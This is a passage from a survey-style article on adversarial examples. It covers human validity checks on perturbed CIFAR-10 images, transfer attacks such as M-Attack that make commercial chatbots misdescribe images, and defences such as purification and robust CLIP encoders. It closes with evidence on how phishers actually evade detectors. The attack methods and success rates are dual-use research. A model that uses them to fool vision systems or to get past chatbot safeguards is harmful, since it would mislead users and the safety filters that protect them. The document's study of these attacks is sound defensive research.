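The three people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures on average. The team assumed that these people would have labelled the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, and so estimated human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the plateau that the team's scaling laws predict. The table shows the effect of removing the invalid pictures.

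| Test pictures | Record model | People (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| The 9,273 that remain without the invalid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% |

The model's score rises by almost 6 points, but it still trails people by the same 17 points. The raters could still recognise the original class in 72% of the pictures that the model got wrong, so most of its errors are genuine.

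The model also misclassifies 632 of the test pictures without any attack, so the attack caused 1,997 of the 2,629 errors. Between 1,270 and 1,902 of the attack's successes were true adversarial examples, depending on how many of the invalid pictures were among those 632. Counting only true adversarial examples would lower the attack success rate from 21.3% to between 13.6% and 20.3%.

The figure of 727 could be too high or too low. There were only three human raters, who belonged to the team that built the model and knew that the pictures were perturbed. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they also got more than a tenth of the unaltered ones wrong. The pictures are tiny, and some probably counted as invalid because they were hard to recognise even before the attack. However, the rule for validity was lenient, since one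 confident rater or two lucky guesses were enough.

A study of one model cannot test premise 2, that the share of invalid pictures is growing. The same raters would also have to label the pictures that fooled earlier robust models, such as the 2017 model from Mądry's group.

### How small perturbations mislead people

Experiments with larger photographs allow a rough comparison between undefended and robust networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations on ten ordinary networks, some with an added layer that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 steps, enough for people to notice, so that the networks confused cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, or broccoli with cabbage.

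Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between the two classes. As a control, the researchers added the same perturbations upside down, which should degrade a picture about as much without pushing it towards the other class. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 did worse on the attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, and 22 did worse on the attacked pictures than on the controls. People with unlimited time generally still saw the right animal.

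Veerabadran and colleagues report an experiment with the same number of people in each group as an earlier one, so it probably uses the same data rather than being a replication. They also gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. The error rate was 13.5% with the real perturbation and 8.9% with the control.

In their experiments with two altered copies of one image, people had unlimited time to choose. In one of these experiments, at a budget of 2 steps, people followed the perturbation in 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network not used to compute the perturbations followed them 85.3% of the time. When people had to classify a single picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. These perturbations therefore slightly influence people's judgement but rarely change what they think the picture shows.

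*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests a possible reason for the nudge. It hypothesizes that many fragile features are small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless patterns.

Researchers disagree about how much people and networks respond to the same features of adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could reliably predict the labels networks give these images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and networks, which fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as the choice of images and the answer options.

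Perturbations computed on robust networks affect what people see much more than those computed on undefended networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, computed perturbations on an undefended ResNet-50 and on three copies adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds to 119 people, who chose among nine kinds of animal. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 3 stopped people from reporting the original animal about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. The undefended network's perturbations had very little effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

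But a budget of 30 is large enough to move every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by about 20 steps if spread evenly. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 length of at most 6.1, and people chose the target animal more than 10% of the time only once the length reached about 9. Most people would probably still see the original animal at that usual budget. People also needed a perturbation about twice as large as a similar robust network did to make errors at the same rate. This fits the CIFAR-10 study, in which most of the pictures that fooled the model did not fool the raters.

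The comparison between the trained networks is also relevant to premise 2. Perturbations from the network trained at 3 affected people more than those from the network trained at 1, but those from the network trained at 10 were less effective for a given budget. The evidence supports a clear difference between undefended and robust models, but not a steady rise in the effect on people as models become more robust.

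Later studies extend this work more than they repeat it:

- Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, used a robust network to strengthen the features of the correct class. People then recognised animals more accurately, while standard image enhancement did not help. Gaziv and DiCarlo are among the authors, so this is not independent confirmation.
- *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) created pictures near the border between two classes, such as bird and monkey, to steer what individual people reported.
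- *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used brain scans and found brain-like responses to targeted perturbations in models built on robust networks, but not in models built on standard ones.

Even so, robust networks do not see the way people do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites research in which the networks' pattern of errors differed from people's.

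### Models that ignore real changes

If a small perturbation makes a picture of a horse look like a dog to people, a model that keeps the label "horse" is wrong, but the benchmark counts its answer as robust. Such a model is too invariant, whereas a model is too sensitive if its answer changes when the object has not. Gaziv and colleagues cite *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and others, 2020) for special cases in which small changes alter what people see.

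The CIFAR-10 study shows how a benchmark can reward too much invariance. A model with 100% robust accuracy would have to give all 727 invalid pictures their original labels, including about 280 in which most raters saw something else. A model scoring above 92.73% would have to give at least one invalid picture its original label.

Adversarial training may teach this kind of error directly. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the ten-step attack from their training procedure to a picture of a horse, and the result looked to people like either a horse or a dog. A model trained on this picture would still have to learn to label it "horse".

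When Srinivas and colleagues increased the emphasis on robustness far enough, their networks also became insensitive to plausible changes. Accuracy fell steeply, and the gradients looked less like objects again. The researchers call this excessive robustness and suggest that no model should be more robust than the best possible classifier.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid pictures from the benchmark. Their list covers only pictures that an attack on one model made invalid, and attacks on other models would probably invalidate different ones. They also call for attacks that produce only valid pictures, which would require a limit based on what people see as well as on how much each colour value changes.

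## Models that imperceptible perturbations still fool

The robust accuracies reported so far are for classifiers trained or built to resist attacks. Most vision systems in everyday use, including the image encoders inside many chatbots, have had no such training. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly made commercial chatbots describe one picture as if it were another. They changed each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255 and had no access to the models' internals.

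### How a chatbot reads a picture

A vision-language model takes images and text as input. Usually, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a projector converts these into a form that a language model can process alongside the user's words. The language model then generates the answer.

Many developers take their encoder from a public model such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder were trained together so that a photograph and its caption get similar embeddings. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that models built on such encoders may inherit their weaknesses.

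An attacker with full access to a vision language model can use PGD much as they would on a classifier. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates this on the open model PaliGemma 2. Shown a red traffic light and asked "should I stop or go?", the model answers "stop". The attack treats every possible next word as a class and raises the logit of "go" relative to that of "stop". After four steps, the logit of "stop" was still 1.3 higher, but "go" led by 4.2 after eight steps and by 8.1 after twenty. The same procedure made the model answer "eject", a word the designers of a driving system might never have planned for.

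*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that ignores the language model and uses only the encoder's gradients. This saves a lot of memory and time, and the attack still works against several models. Zimmerman (2026) reports in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* that altered images can also weaken a chatbot's safeguards against harmful answers.

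### Success above 90% in 2025

Commercial developers keep their weights secret, so outsiders have to rely on transfer attacks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, computed perturbations on three public CLIP encoders and then showed the altered pictures to commercial models. Their method, M-Attack, starts from a source picture x, say of a dog, and an unrelated target picture t, say of a child eating cake. It looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

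average over encoders f of cos( f(crop(x + δ)), f(crop(t)) )

while no colour value moves by more than ε. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. At each of 300 steps, the attack cuts a random piece out of each picture, covering at least half of it, and enlarges the piece to full size. It then moves the source's colour values according to the sign of the gradient.

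The attack's success against commercial models depends heavily on the random cropping. When Li's group matched whole pictures instead, that variant had the highest similarity on the CLIP encoders but the lowest success against the commercial models. The perturbation had probably fitted quirks of the encoders used to compute it.

To score an attack, the group asked the same commercial model to describe the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. The table gives the results for 100 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

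| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 5% | 29% |

At 16/255, the attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4.5 and 94% against the reasoning model o1, so neither resisted it better than GPT-4o. The headline success rate of over 90% therefore holds only for OpenAI's models, and only at four times the usual ImageNet perturbation budget. All of these models are now several generations old.

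### Tests on models from 2026

The same laboratory has since tested newer models with an improved attack, M-Attack-V2. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* identifies a weakness in the first version: its gradients were almost unrelated from one step to the next, even when the crops overlapped heavily. A vision transformer's patches lie on a fixed grid, so a slight shift changes the contents of every patch. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from ten crops at each step, which keeps the directions they have in common. It also aims at a few extra pictures similar to the target.

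The first three columns of results come from 100 pairs of pictures and the last from 1,000.

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The group tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 100 pairs at 16/255 and fooled it 97% of the time, though results from 100 pairs are rough. Another run at 16/255 fooled GPT-6 Astra 60% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 76% of the time, so the last column is the safest guide.

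Jia's group reached similar conclusions with an attack that matches clusters of patches as well as whole images. The attack also varies brightness and colour balance so that the perturbation depends less on how any one model processes images. In August 2026 the group tested it on 1,000 pairs at 16/255 and required a similarity score of at least 0.5. It succeeded on 61.4% of pairs against GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% against Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash.

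Changes made with a budget of 16/255 are not always imperceptible. In the visibility test of M-Attack-V2, people noticed a large minority of the pictures altered at that budget, and correctly identified 98% of the unaltered ones. They noticed fewer at 8/255, where the attack still succeeded about half the time against the GPT-6 models and nearly always against Grok 4.7. The evidence against an unqualified version of the claim therefore doesn't depend on the larger budget.

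At 4/255, most of the models in the table resisted at least 80% of the attacks. These attacks were targeted and made without the models' weights, so the result is not evidence of robustness in the sense used for classifiers. An attacker with the weights would almost certainly succeed more often, but only the developers can run that test.

### Are newer models harder to fool?

The laboratory reran the original M-Attack on the newer models at 16/255, which allows a rough comparison over time. Against OpenAI's models, its success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra. Against Anthropic's, it rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. A different language model judged the newer tests, but that is unlikely to explain changes this large in opposite directions.

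OpenAI may have trained its newer models to resist perturbations, or it may have switched to an encoder less similar to CLIP. Some evidence favours the second explanation. When the laboratory computed M-Attack-V2 on two other public models as well as the CLIP encoders, success rose from 60% to 73% against GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% against GPT-6.1 Sol, so at least part of the apparent resistance came from the attackers' choice of encoders.

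### How the definition of success changes the figures

The similarity threshold strongly affects these results. At a threshold of 0.9, which requires the two descriptions to be nearly equivalent, the attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded on only 3.8% of pairs against GPT-5.4, 4.0% against Gemini 3 Flash and 12.1% against Claude Opus 4.6.

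For a second measure, people listed keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and a language model checked how many of them the description matched. With M-Attack-V2 at 16/255, GPT-6 Astra's description matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 69% of pictures, at least half for 50%, and all of them for 20%.

Some of those matches are accidental. AttackVLM, an older attack that almost never works on these models, still reached the quarter mark for about 14% of pictures. But its success rate on the 0.3 similarity measure was at most 2%, so chance resemblances seldom pass that threshold. The usual success rate is a fair measure of how often the model reports something of the target's subject, but a poor one of how accurately it describes the target. The looser measure is more relevant to an attacker who only wants the model to misreport the original subject.

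### Why perturbations transfer

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides transfer into two steps. First, a perturbation that the attacker computed on one image encoder must change the output of the target's encoder. Then the changed embeddings must pass through the projector and the language model and change the answer. The first step is guaranteed if the target uses the same public encoder as the attacker. Many studies assume this setup or one close to it.

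Different encoders can still share weaknesses, because networks that learn from similar data should pick up many of the same fragile features. Li's group also hypothesises that all these models learn to identify the main objects in a picture, whatever their training data. A perturbation that carries recognisable traces of the target's main object has a good chance of affecting an unfamiliar encoder. This fits the examples from M-Attack-V2, where successful perturbations contain clearer shapes from the target picture than failed ones.

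The attack's success also depends on the encoders used to compute the perturbation. In one experiment, the M-Attack-V2 researchers used pairs of CLIP encoders, with both encoders in a pair cutting pictures into patches of the same size. Against Claude 3.7, the perturbations succeeded on 70% of pictures when the patches were 32 pixels wide, 16% when they were 16 pixels wide, and 6% when they were 14 pixels wide. Against GPT-4o, the two smaller sizes worked better, each succeeding on about 95% of pictures, compared with 79% for the largest. Combining encoders with different patch sizes made the attack more likely to succeed across all the targets.

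Zhang's group found a further obstacle for attackers, which is that different models can rely on different parts of a picture. For each pair of models, the group took the most important fifth of the patches for each model and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. SigLIP, the encoder in PaliGemma 2, scored 0.16 against one CLIP encoder and 0.10 against another, close to the score of about 0.11 expected from random choices. An attack that only disrupts the patches its own encoder relies on may therefore miss those that matter to the target. The group's attack concentrates on regions that match a caption of the picture, which are more consistent between models.

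Reasoning does little to protect a model, because it works from the encoder's output. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of pictures against o3, a 2025 model that can zoom in on parts of an image as it reasons. In some cases o3 detected something odd in the picture and examined it, but still described the attacker's target. With GPT-5, raising the reasoning effort from low to high lowered the attack's success rate only from 100% to 99%.

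### Filtering the image first

A developer who can't replace the encoder could clean each picture before passing it to the model. Jia's group tried six such filters with six commercial models and 100 pairs. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. JPEG compression lowered this to 80.3%, a median filter to 60.5%, and DISCO, a learned purifier, to 58.7%.

Stronger purification worked better in the M-Attack-V2 tests, which applied DiffPure to adversarial images aimed at older models. With a light setting, attacks still succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-4o, 56% on Gemini 2.5 and 20% on Claude 3.7. A heavier setting cut all three rates to between 6% and 8%, but at that strength DiffPure nearly regenerates the image, so it may also remove details the user needs. Neither group adapted its attack to the filters, and adaptive attacks have broken DiffPure before.

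### Does scale bring robustness without adversarial training?

Larger models trained on more images might become robust without any special training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, examined 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested each with six kinds of change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
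- two families of semi-transparent geometric masks
- manipulations with objects from the COCO photo collection
- corruptions such as noise and blur
- artistic renderings of the same kinds of object.

The average attack success rate fell by 13.4 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights. On this trend, attacks would fool a model with 26 million weights on about 42% of the pictures it normally gets right, and one with 1.1 billion weights on about 20%.

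A tenfold increase in training images went with a fall of only 3.2 points. Even that probably overstates the effect of data, because larger models also tended to have larger training sets. When the group fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data went with a fall of about half a point, and a tenfold increase in weights with a fall of 12.5 points.

Careful selection of training images seems to have mattered more than their number. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, had an average attack success rate of 10.3%. It was trained on 142 million selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many were almost as robust. Models trained on loosely filtered web images were often less robust than expected from the size of their training sets.

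These results don't show that scale protects against imperceptible perturbations. The changes in the study are visible, have no size limit and don't use the model's gradients. Most are also the same for every model rather than aimed at one network's weaknesses, so a model that resists them won't necessarily resist pixel attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

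Jia's results show that a much larger chatbot can be just as easy to fool. The attack succeeded on 82.1% of pairs against the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, and on 82.3% against the 72-billion-weight version. Almost all of the extra weights are in the language model, which receives only the encoder's already incorrect output, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from a much larger encoder.

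### Robust versions of CLIP

Researchers have applied adversarial training to CLIP-style encoders in several ways. The one that takes the least compute starts from an encoder that is already trained. In Robust CLIP, Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tune such an encoder to keep its embedding of an attacked picture close to the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered picture. Because the embeddings keep their meaning, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the language model.

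*Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that a lightweight approach to adversarial training made CLIP much worse on unaltered pictures. The paper's alternative, ΔCLIP, uses adversarial training from the start of pretraining. The model must match each caption with its picture after an attack alters the picture to cause a mismatch. ΔCLIP kept CLIP's ability to classify pictures into categories it was never specifically trained on, and vision-language models built on ΔCLIP also became more robust.

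Another approach starts with a classifier that is already robust. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear map from such a classifier's internal features to CLIP's embeddings. The most robust results came from AdvXL, a family of encoders adversarially trained on web-scale collections of captioned images and then on ImageNet. Encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did worse, so scale seems to help here when combined with adversarial training.

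CLIP takes both images and text, and a robust image encoder protects only the image input. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues therefore developed adversarial fine-tuning for the text encoder (*Robustness in Both Domains*, 2025). It improved accuracy on attacked text while preserving the performance of the robust image encoders.

Commercial developers seldom explain how they train their encoders, but the reasons to avoid these methods are fairly clear. The methods require extra computation, which is a heavy burden for CLIP-style models because they learn from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures. They can also reduce performance on ordinary inputs. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested classification, labelling of image regions and question answering under difficult natural variations, and found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. A developer who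 adopted robust CLIP would give every user a less capable model to protect against attacks that few of them may ever meet.

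## What attackers outside the laboratory need

Most deployed vision models remain vulnerable to imperceptible perturbations, but attackers don't necessarily use them. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter needs an altered version that gets through and still serves its purpose. Hiding the change takes extra effort, which is worthwhile only if somebody would otherwise notice it and act on it.

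### Five kinds of attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker may submit to the model.

| Type of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match |
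| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks real to a person | Passing guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries certain content | Spam, which has to deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the usual pixel attack, the attacker must start from a given image and change it only slightly. This comes closest to requiring a change that people can't see. Gilmer's group found well over fifty papers that used these rules, but no real product or service where an attacker would have to follow them. The group accepts that a less noticeable change may work for longer or be easier to deny. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different image.

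Some people alter their own photographs before posting them so that image generators cannot learn their faces. This newer use comes closer to needing imperceptible changes, because they want the photographs to look the same as before. However, they are protecting themselves, and their target is a generator rather than a classifier.

### A banned picture, a passport photo and a road sign

Suppose a platform blocks a known picture and someone wants to upload it again. The altered copy must still show the same person or scene, but viewers have no reason to compare it with the original file. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people who pirate broadcasts already crop the video or film a television screen. Such changes can alter nearly every pixel by far more than 8 steps. The uploader may also have few chances to refine an attack, because the platform can ban the account after the first attempt.

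A passport photo has to pass a closer inspection, because an official compares it with the applicant's face. An applicant might want face-recognition software to match the photo to somebody else. The official never sees an earlier version of the file, so the photo only has to look like an ordinary portrait of the applicant. A tiny perturbation would work, but so might a visible change to the lighting or a slight change to the shape of the face. Gilmer's group discuss a similar case, in which an attacker must impersonate someone at a guarded checkpoint. They expect the attacker to prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses that fool only the software, because the disguise also fools the guard.

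Although researchers often use road signs to explain why small perturbations are dangerous, an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. A fallen sign may soon attract a repair crew, so an attacker might prefer a less conspicuous change that looks like graffiti or wear. Such a change doesn't need to stay within a few steps per colour value.

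### What phishers do

Phishing websites imitate the login pages of banks and other companies to steal passwords. Some detectors use vision models to compare a page's appearance with the real brand's, so criminals have a direct reason to fool these models.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines the logs of a commercial phishing detector built from several image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of web pages and flagged 9,174 as uncertain, for human analysts to check. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, and worked out how each had confused the detector. The most common tricks, sometimes combined on one page, were restyling the impersonated company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23), cropping (20) and leaving out its name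 (16). None of these tricks requires the attacker to compute a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-reading software for decades.

This is good evidence that methods that take little effort work, but it can't show that nobody uses gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged this in their 2023 slides on the study, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also includes only pages that left the detector uncertain. If a perturbation had made the detector confident that a page was harmless, the analysts would not have seen that page.

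A larger study partly fills this gap because it included reported phishing pages whether or not a detector had caught them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on about 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 and analysed 6,000 failures by hand. Phishers had removed login forms, deleted or recoloured logos, and in one case written "facebook" in capitals. Some logos also resembled harmless ones closely enough to mislead the models. Logo perturbations computed by the researchers defeated detectors too, so ineffectiveness doesn't seem to be the reason criminals avoid pixel attacks.

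The effort required is a more likely reason. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four layers of spam defence, which check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and finally forbidden content. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer stopped them, so they learn little about the image classifier. The paper also quotes the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who considers gradient-based optimisation little work compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature.

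Phishers also have to deceive people. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, ran two studies with 470 participants in total. Participants recognised phishing more easily on real pages that had bypassed the commercial detector than on ordinary phishing pages. The researchers also altered pages themselves in four ways. Added typos made people more suspicious, but a new background image did not, even though it changed far more of the page. Phishers therefore have a reason to avoid changes that look suspicious, but the number of pixels a change alters is a poor predictor of whether people will find it suspicious.

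### Why physical attacks use patches

An attacker who can submit a file directly to a model controls every colour value. Many attackers have less control, because platforms shrink and compress uploads, and a road sign reaches the classifier through a camera.

Shrinking a picture replaces neighbouring pixels with something close to their average. If a perturbation moves each pixel in a 4 by 4 block up or down at random by 8 steps, the average of the 16 pixels typically moves by 8/√16, or 2 steps. A sticker that darkens all 16 by 100 steps still darkens the average by 100. JPEG compression describes each small block of a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and usually rounds the fine ones most heavily. Printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and an error of a few steps can be as large as the whole perturbation. Cameras add blur and noise.

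Attackers can prepare for this by looking for a perturbation δ that minimises

average over t of loss(f(t(x + δ)), target)

where each t is a random combination of changes such as resizing, blurring or dimming. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. A perturbation that works on average across many such changes has a better chance of surviving a real camera. Compression alone is also a weak defence, since JPEG barely reduced the success of the 16/255 attacks on commercial chatbots.

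On objects in the street, attackers generally abandon small changes for patches or stickers, which can change colours by any amount within a limited area. The drawback, described in *The Outline of Deception* (2025), is that making a patch more effective tends to make it more conspicuous.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a small test on a real "Speed Limit 35" sign. The researchers attached two printed, bar-shaped patches that covered about 19% of the sign and photographed it from four distances between 76 and 458 centimetres. Four ordinary networks each classified the four photographs and were right in 6 of the 16 cases. Versions of the same networks trained with the paper's defence were right in 12. With only four photographs of one sign, these numbers are only a rough guide. The researchers had also computed the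 patches on other models, so patches computed on the defended networks might fool them more often.

An attack that fools a classifier may still fail against the sign-recognition system in a car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested physical attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested. A likely reason is that some systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker has to prevent detection in every frame until the car has passed. If an attack had an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, it would hide the sign in all of 20 frames only 12% of the time. Making a false sign appear is easier, because a single detection may be enough. With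 an independent 10% chance per frame, a false sign would appear at least once in 20 frames 88% of the time.

Visible patches can also control a vehicle's steering. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers showed patches on a phone screen to a test vehicle programmed to drive straight. In one of two test environments, a patch designed to steer it right turned the steering by 10.0 degrees on average, and a "straight" patch brought it back to 0.2 degrees. The researchers had optimised the patches under random changes in brightness, contrast, scale and blur.

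### Getting fake images past a detector

People who post AI-generated pictures may want them to pass as photographs, even after a platform has processed them. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) simulated this situation in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures from ten prompts, added an equal number of real photographs, and trained two detectors to tell the generated pictures from the real ones. One detector used a CLIP encoder.

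The attack used projected gradient descent (PGD) to optimise the perturbation through simulated resizing, compression and screenshots. It could change each colour value by at most 16 steps, and only within a strip at the top or bottom covering 22% of the picture's height, where memes often have captions. Before the attack, the CLIP-based detector mistook 5.5% of the fake pictures for real ones. Adding the same perturbation to the bottom of every fake raised this to 34.5%.

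They also computed a separate perturbation for each picture and report that the detector then accepted 78.0% of the fakes. That contradicts the 88.5% accuracy they give for the same attack. If half the test pictures are fake, missing 78% of them would limit accuracy to 61%. In a second analysis in the paper, the detector accepted 35.6% of the fakes (95% confidence interval 28.9% to 42.2%), which is consistent with the 82.0% accuracy reported there. About a third is therefore the safer estimate.

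Even that lower rate shows that fine perturbations can survive processing the attacker has planned for, at least in simulation. But the attacker had full access to the detector, and the researchers did not test real platforms or ask people whether they noticed the strip. An attacker who can add a caption could also use solid lettering and ignore the limit of 16 steps, but the researchers did not test whether that would work as well.

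### Small budgets as a minimal test

One reply to Gilmer's group is that small-budget tests were never meant to describe real attackers. Ian Goodfellow helped develop these tests and also co-wrote the group's critique. According to the critique, he and his colleagues intended the tests as a "toy problem" that would be easy to evaluate. An image very close to a labelled one should normally have the same label, so a computer can score millions of altered images without a person checking what they show. The researchers hoped that solutions would also work on harder problems.

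The test is also logically justified. Attackers who are allowed to make large changes can make tiny ones too, so a model that fails on tiny changes is not secure against those attackers either. Goodfellow adds that a model's error rate matters less for security than whether an attacker can find its errors easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The gradient-sign attack produces errors with all three properties.

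Passing the test shows much less than failing it, because a classifier that passes can still be fooled by other kinds of changes. Nobody had yet broken the digit classifier from Mądry's group within its ℓ∞ budget when Gilmer and colleagues tried changing the background pixels freely while leaving the digits alone. Its robust accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing randomly oriented lines across the digits also fooled it. This attack required no access to the model's weights and took a median of only six attempts to cause an error.

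A defence that lowers clean accuracy may even help an attacker who makes no changes at all and simply submits ordinary pictures until one is misclassified. Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how common pixel attacks are. On CIFAR-10, the best standard model classifies 99.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, and presumably almost none under attack. Bartoldson's robust model scores 93.68% and 73.71%. If attackers perturb a share a of all pictures, the robust model gives more correct answers when

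a × 73.71 > (1 − a) × (99.5 − 93.68)

that is, when a is above about 7.3%. A similar comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce for another defence puts the threshold at 7.1%. Few services are likely to face perturbed pictures that often, though a single error can matter far more in a security system than in this calculation.

### Have criminals changed their methods?

There seems to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a criminal fooling a vision classifier with an imperceptible perturbation. The patches on the speed-limit sign and the phone screen were research demonstrations. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes another, in which researchers projected a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle and a self-driving system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. This error could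 trigger braking. Ordinary repeated patterns such as fences can cause similar errors without an attacker.

Older records contain little more. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of over 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with new ones and counted 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors, but it relies on earlier work.

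The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that they aren't happening, because companies have little reason to publicise a breach and victims may never notice a successful invisible perturbation. In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) argue that attackers increasingly exploit AI security threats in practice, and describe incident reporting as an emerging practice, but AI security covers much more than altered images. Real attackers can also keep a harmful page away from the detector altogether by cloaking, which shows automated scanners something harmless. For *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months, and had to build a system that could overcome cloaking to analyse them.

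Research topics are a poor guide to criminal behaviour. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% used image data, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% included experiments on real systems. Researchers have since paid more attention to restyled and newly generated images, but phishers and spammers were using visible changes before robust classifiers existed. Nothing suggests that they tried imperceptible perturbations and gave them up because defences improved.

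The best evidence on what criminals prefer dates from 2021 to 2023 and comes mostly from phishing. Their preference could change if AI agents make gradient attacks easy enough for people without specialist knowledge to carry out.

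## Attacks that change an image visibly but keep its meaning

In a semantic attack, the attacker visibly changes an image's colours, pose, style or background but keeps its meaning. For example, a phisher might recolour a bank's logo, and visitors may still take the page for the bank's. Attackers have more freedom without a perturbation budget, but the image's original label may no longer hold, so somebody has to check it.

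### Who decides what an altered image shows?

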